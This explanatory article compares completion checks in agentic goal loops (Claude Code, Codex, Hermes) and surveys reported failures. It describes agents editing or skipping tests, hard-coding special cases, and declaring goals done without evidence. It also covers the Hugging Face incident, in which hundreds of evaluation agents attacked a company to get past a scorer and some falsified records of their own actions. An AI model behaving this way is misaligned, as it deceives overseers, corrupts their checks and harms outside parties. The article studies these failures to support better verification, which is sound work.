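Several coding tools now let a user state a stopping rule in one sentence and leave the agent running until the condition is met. The practice grew out of Ralph, a simple script popularised by the programmer Geoffrey Huntley in 2025, which gives a coding agent the same prompt over and over. Each run starts with an empty context, but the files from earlier runs remain, so the agent can continue from them. The simplest version of the loop has no stopping rule, so someone has to interrupt it.

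HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* describes an early failure in which a developer ran the loop on specifications that nobody had read properly. The specifications were wrong and so was the output. The developer concluded that people who don't know what end state they want, or how they will test for it, probably won't know what to do when the loop finishes.

A plugin for Claude Code later added two ways to stop. According to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, the plugin intercepts each attempt to end the session and feeds the prompt back in until Claude writes an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or reaches a maximum number of iterations. The phrase is only Claude's own claim that it has finished.

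OpenAI added a similar loop to Codex on 30 April 2026 with the `/goal` command. Willison (2026) calls it OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*. Claude Code also has a `/goal` command, but the two tools check in different ways whether the work is done.

### Claude Code's goal command

The user types `/goal` followed by a condition of up to 4,000 characters, such as all tests in a certain folder passing. According to Anthropic, the condition is also the first instruction, so Claude starts work without a separate prompt.

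When Claude finishes a turn, the software sends the condition and the conversation so far to a smaller, faster model, which returns a verdict and a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. If it is "met", the software clears the goal and records it as achieved. If it is "impossible", meaning the condition can never hold, the software clears the goal and records a failure.

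The evaluator can read only the conversation transcript and cannot run commands or open files. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate. For example, if Claude runs the tests, the evaluator can read the result in the transcript.

Anthropic points out that a fresh model, not the one doing the work, makes the decision. This should help with one kind of bias, since the evaluator has no draft of its own to overrate. But the generator still chooses which commands to run and what to print, so it controls the evidence. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research with a goal command modelled on Codex's, gives its judge even less evidence. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, the judge decides from the agent's last response, so it might see a sentence reporting that twelve tests passed but not the test output.

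To avoid wasting turns, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user if Claude replies to the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool. The goal remains set. To avoid judging the work too early, Claude Code also skips the evaluation when a turn ends while a background command is still running.

The goal command is a wrapper around a stop hook, which runs whenever Claude finishes a turn. Users can also write their own stop hook in a settings file. According to Anthropic's comparison of the options, the user's script or prompt then determines whether the session continues.

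For the invoice function, a script could run the twelve tests on the saved files and keep the session going until they all pass. This is an external-evidence verifier, and nothing Claude writes in the conversation can change its result. Claude could still change the result by editing the tests, or the script if it has permission. A script can also check only what someone can express in code, while the evaluator can at least try to judge a condition such as "the design document's acceptance criteria all hold".

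### Codex Goals

In Codex, the agent that does the work also decides when it has finished. OpenAI's *Prompting* describes the goal text as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. The agent has a tool for changing the goal's status, which accepts only "complete" and "blocked" from the agent, according to 60ke's reading of the published source code in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*. Users control pausing, resuming and clearing the goal, and the software applies the budget limits.

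After each turn, the software checks whether it may start another. Shi lists in *Codex Source Dive (II)* what can prevent this, including a waiting message from the user, an exhausted budget, and a previous turn that did no countable work. If nothing does, the software adds a hidden message to the agent's context with the goal, the tokens used so far, and instructions for a completion audit.

The agent starts the audit by assuming that the goal is not complete. It must derive concrete requirements from the goal and verify them against the current state. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* lists changed files, test results, benchmark output and generated documents as suitable evidence. The prompt tells the agent not to shrink the goal to match the work already done, and adds that the audit "must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work". Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in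 Codex CLI*, reports that the prompt also forbids the agent to accept proxy signals. Passing tests are not enough if the goal includes requirements that the tests do not cover.

These instructions address the right failure, but they rely on the generator to follow them. Shi argues that a goal is not a loop that runs until the model declares itself done, because the software has to approve every new turn. The software does control whether the agent can continue, but a successful ending still depends on the agent declaring that it is done, and OpenAI's guide describes no separate program or model that checks the audit.

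OpenAI also gives two different accounts of how certain the agent has to be. *Using Goals in Codex* warns against counting a goal as complete just because the model believes it is probably done. *Follow a goal* tells users that Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has met the stopping condition, and that they need not monitor the run. Confidence is a weaker standard than evidence, and in the robot benchmark described earlier, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex sometimes claimed success after a failed attempt.

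*Follow a goal* also suggests using the command to improve prompts until an evaluation suite reaches a target score. Codex inspects the failing cases, edits the prompt and runs the suite again. Because the same cases guide the edits and determine when the loop stops, the user needs a held-out set to measure how well the prompt works on new cases.

An agent may declare the goal blocked only after the same obstacle has persisted for at least three consecutive turns. This prevents it from giving up at the first error. But if the obstacle is a test that rejects correct code, the rule also keeps the agent working against that test for longer, and in Vaid's experiments cheating became more common because honest attempts kept failing.

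When a run reaches its token budget, the software marks the goal as budget-limited rather than successful and tells the agent to start no new substantive work, summarise its progress, list what remains and leave the user with a clear next step. *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the budget as advisory because the session gets an instruction to wrap up rather than a hard stop. The current turn can finish, which avoids leaving a change half applied, but total token use can exceed the budget.

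Shi gives the example of a web page whose response time has to fall below 120 milliseconds. If the agent has only reduced it from 180 to 130 when the budget runs out, the goal is unmet, and the recorded status reflects that.

### "All tests pass" in both tools

Suppose a user sets the goal "all tests pass" for the invoice function and its twelve tests. In Claude Code, Claude edits the function and runs the tests, and two fail. The evaluator checks the output and returns "not yet met", citing the two failures. After another turn, the output shows twelve passes, the evaluator returns "met", and the loop ends. In Codex, the agent gets the same two failures, continues under the hidden prompt, and marks the goal complete after an audit that should include checking the latest test results.

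Both loops can also end on bad work:

| What the agent did | Claude Code's evaluator | Codex's audit | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran only eight of the twelve tests | May accept if the conversation never mentions the other four | Can run all twelve | An exact test command |
| Edited the function after the last test run | Has to notice the order of events | Can run the tests again | A required run after the last edit |
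| Weakened or skipped a failing test | Can notice only if the conversation shows the change | Can compare the files, but the same agent made the change | A ban on editing tests, with a comparison against the original files |
| Added a special case for each test | Sees twelve genuine passes | Sees twelve genuine passes | Tests that the agent never sees |

Codex has an advantage in the first two rows because its agent can collect new evidence during the audit, but only if the agent does the extra run. In the third row, Claude Code has an advantage because its evaluator is a different model, although that model is small and may have to find a single edit in a very long conversation.

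A better condition specifies the check. Anthropic suggests wording such as "`npm test` exits 0", where zero is the code a program returns when it succeeds. This identifies the command to run and gives the evaluator a specific result to look for. The result can still be misleading, since many test programs return zero even when they have skipped some tests. And if the agent pipes the output through a second program to shorten it, the shell normally reports the second program's exit code, which can be zero even though the tests failed.

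Anthropic also recommends constraints, such as a rule that no other test file may change. A constraint limits what Claude may do and gives the evaluator something else to check. Evidence that Claude followed it has to appear in the conversation. A comparison with the version from before the goal began would reveal an edited test, even if the agent had committed the edit. A clean result from `git status` would not rule out such an edit, because the command lists only uncommitted changes.

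Anthropic suggests limiting turns by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. The limit leaves fewer chances for a false acceptance. The judge in the earlier example has a 64% chance of passing an unchanged wrong answer within 20 rounds, and a limit of five rounds cuts that chance to 23%.

This limit is less strict than it looks, because the evaluator judges whether it has been reached from Claude's progress reports in the conversation, which may also contain false claims about the tests. The limit is also part of the condition, so a run that reaches turn 20 with two tests failing has arguably met the condition, and the record could show the goal as achieved. Codex avoids this ambiguity by using a separate status for an exhausted budget. Claude Code users can reduce it by asking Claude to end by stating which tests still fail.

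None of this wording catches the special cases in the last row, because every statement about the tests is true. A stop hook can close most of the other gaps if its script runs the full suite from a protected copy of the tests. The script could also catch special cases by running held-out tests, but it should then return only pass or fail, because Claude could write special cases for any failing inputs the script printed. Repeated submissions can reveal what hidden tests check, so running them only once, at the end, is safer.

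### When the audit instructions disappear

Codex's audit works only while its instructions are in the agent's context. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex may compact it, summarising the relevant information and discarding the rest. On 28 April 2026, two days before the official release of the goal command, a user reported on GitHub that the summary could lose the goal's audit requirements. Vaughan's *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* lists this report, issue 19910, among the known problems.

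In the sequence the user described, the agent has finished one part of a large job and is testing it when compaction occurs. According to the summary, the task is almost done and only verification remains. The agent then runs the tests, looks at a few changed files and marks the whole goal complete. Codex stores the goal outside the conversation and reinserts it when a new turn starts, but this run ends before that happens.

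The user examined the compacted message and found that it conveyed the audit requirement poorly or not at all. The proposed fix was to insert the full continuation prompt again after compaction, which adds roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens, including the goal. The user tried this locally and reported far fewer premature endings.

The issue report is good evidence that the failure occurred, because it includes what the agent read and what it did next. But it has no counts, and the same person wrote the patch and judged the results, so it is weak evidence of how common the failure was or how well the repair worked. The issue closed on 11 May, but that alone does not show that OpenAI adopted the repair.

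A related benchmark, ConstraintRot, makes the mechanism plausible. Vaughan (2026) summarises it in an article on compaction. Across 1,323 episodes and seven model families, agents never violated a stated policy while its full text was in context. After compaction, the violation rate was 30%, and restoring about 47 tokens of policy text reduced it to zero. The benchmark measured violations of safety rules, not premature completion, so the 30% rate does not carry over to goals.

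A later complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, describes components that Codex called complete although it had not run the acceptance test on the live system. Some tests labelled "integration" used only mocks, which are stand-ins for the real services. The user blames compaction, but the cause is less certain here because agents also do such things in short sessions, and the published rates from benchmarks with hidden tests do not depend on compaction.

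Claude Code sends the condition to its evaluator each time, so the condition should always be available during evaluation. Compaction could still remove the evidence of whether the condition has been met. If a summary replaces the test output with a statement that the tests passed, the evaluator has only the generator's account of the results.

### Goals in professional use

The most detailed account from practice is *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) by Trail of Bits, a security firm that used Codex goals to look for vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. The firm ran the project jointly with OpenAI, so it has a stake in the results, but it reports failures as well as successes.

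One failure that closely matches the theory of proxy objectives occurred while Codex was auditing zlib, a compression library. Codex kept returning to the same part of the code, so the engineers added a coverage requirement to the goal to make it examine more. Coverage had been a reasonable sign of a thorough search, but once it became a target, Codex concentrated on it and its search for bugs got worse.

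The engineers solved this by taking coverage out of the goal. They had Codex identify the five most promising areas, gave each area its own session with the sole goal of finding bugs, and added one session to explore the rest. This division of work ensured that Codex looked at the whole library, and no agent could pursue coverage at the expense of finding bugs.

Codex also tended to skip parts of the code even when told to read all of it. Trail of Bits built aicov, a tool that records which lines the agent has opened, so the engineers don't have to rely on the agent's own claim. Opening a line is only a proxy for understanding it, however. Before a run starts, the engineers now also ask Codex to look for easy ways to satisfy the draft goal without doing the work, and to rewrite the goal to exclude them.

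The wording of a goal affected how runs ended. The goal "find bugs in [X]" didn't define when the task was done, so Codex kept running and reported bugs with no practical importance. A goal can also be too narrow. Codex found no variants of a known bug when the engineers gave it the exact root cause, but it found many when they described the type of bug in one sentence, and the engineers reported nine.

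For another task, the engineers had Codex turn past vulnerabilities into search rules for Semgrep, a tool that finds patterns in code. Each rule had to flag the vulnerable version of the code but not the repaired one. This tests for both missed vulnerabilities and false positives, though on only one pair of examples. The rules led to 11 possible variants of the vulnerabilities across several projects.

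Trail of Bits treats "no bugs found" as an intermediate result and writes its goals so that the tool keeps searching. This can prevent an early stop in heavily audited software. But if the code contains no bug of the required kind, no honest finding can complete the goal, which creates pressure to present a harmless defect as a serious one.

For bugs in the Rust compiler, the firm therefore did not rely on the agent's decision. One judge checked whether each candidate was a real security risk, and a different model then examined the proof that it was exploitable. Candidates that passed both checks went to a person, and the pipeline looked for duplicates before anyone submitted a report. Every Rust bug the firm submitted came from this process. Trail of Bits does not say how many candidates the judges or the person rejected, so we cannot tell how often Codex had declared a worthless finding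 complete.

No published study appears to have measured how often goals in Codex or Claude Code end prematurely or on false claims. The public evidence is anecdotal. People are more likely to report runs that went badly than runs that ended properly, and companies are more likely to publish their successes, so counting either kind of report would not show how often these failures occur.

Vendors could use their own logs to count how many goals ended as achieved, which is the acceptance rate, but not how many of those users had working software. To measure false completion, someone would have to independently check the results of a random sample of finished goals. The sample would also have to include goals that ended as blocked, impossible or out of budget to measure how often runs stop too early. Documentation can't replace these checks, because it describes what an agent is instructed to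 do, and Codex users have seen agents finish without doing it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of agents pursuing a score far beyond the intended bounds occurred during an evaluation, not under a user's goal command. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires them to exploit known software vulnerabilities, when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

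The Decoder, citing OpenAI's early account, reported that the agents had wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. After reading the agents' messages and reasoning, METR concluded instead that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. Much of their effort went into getting past this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented.

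Many of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible by mistake, like the invoice function with a faulty test. The incident is a reason to give agents an acceptable way to report that a task cannot be done, as Claude Code's "impossible" verdict and Codex's "blocked" status do. It does not show that having this option would have prevented the attack.

Some agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Those transcripts came from agents that had joined a collective effort to cheat, so the figure doesn't indicate how common falsification is in ordinary coding sessions. A verifier that sees only the transcript could be misled by a falsified command result even if it read every line.

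METR's account of the motive is an inference. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and the data omitted a small part of the activity. The experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, of which 700 were attackers, but that rate would not apply to other loops because few users run thousands of agents on hacking tasks that include impossible ones.

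The causes are also unclear. Impossible tasks, the ability to communicate, the agents' beliefs about the scorer and their earlier training could all have contributed, and their effects cannot be separated from a single incident. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate how training and deployment conditions produced the most serious ones.
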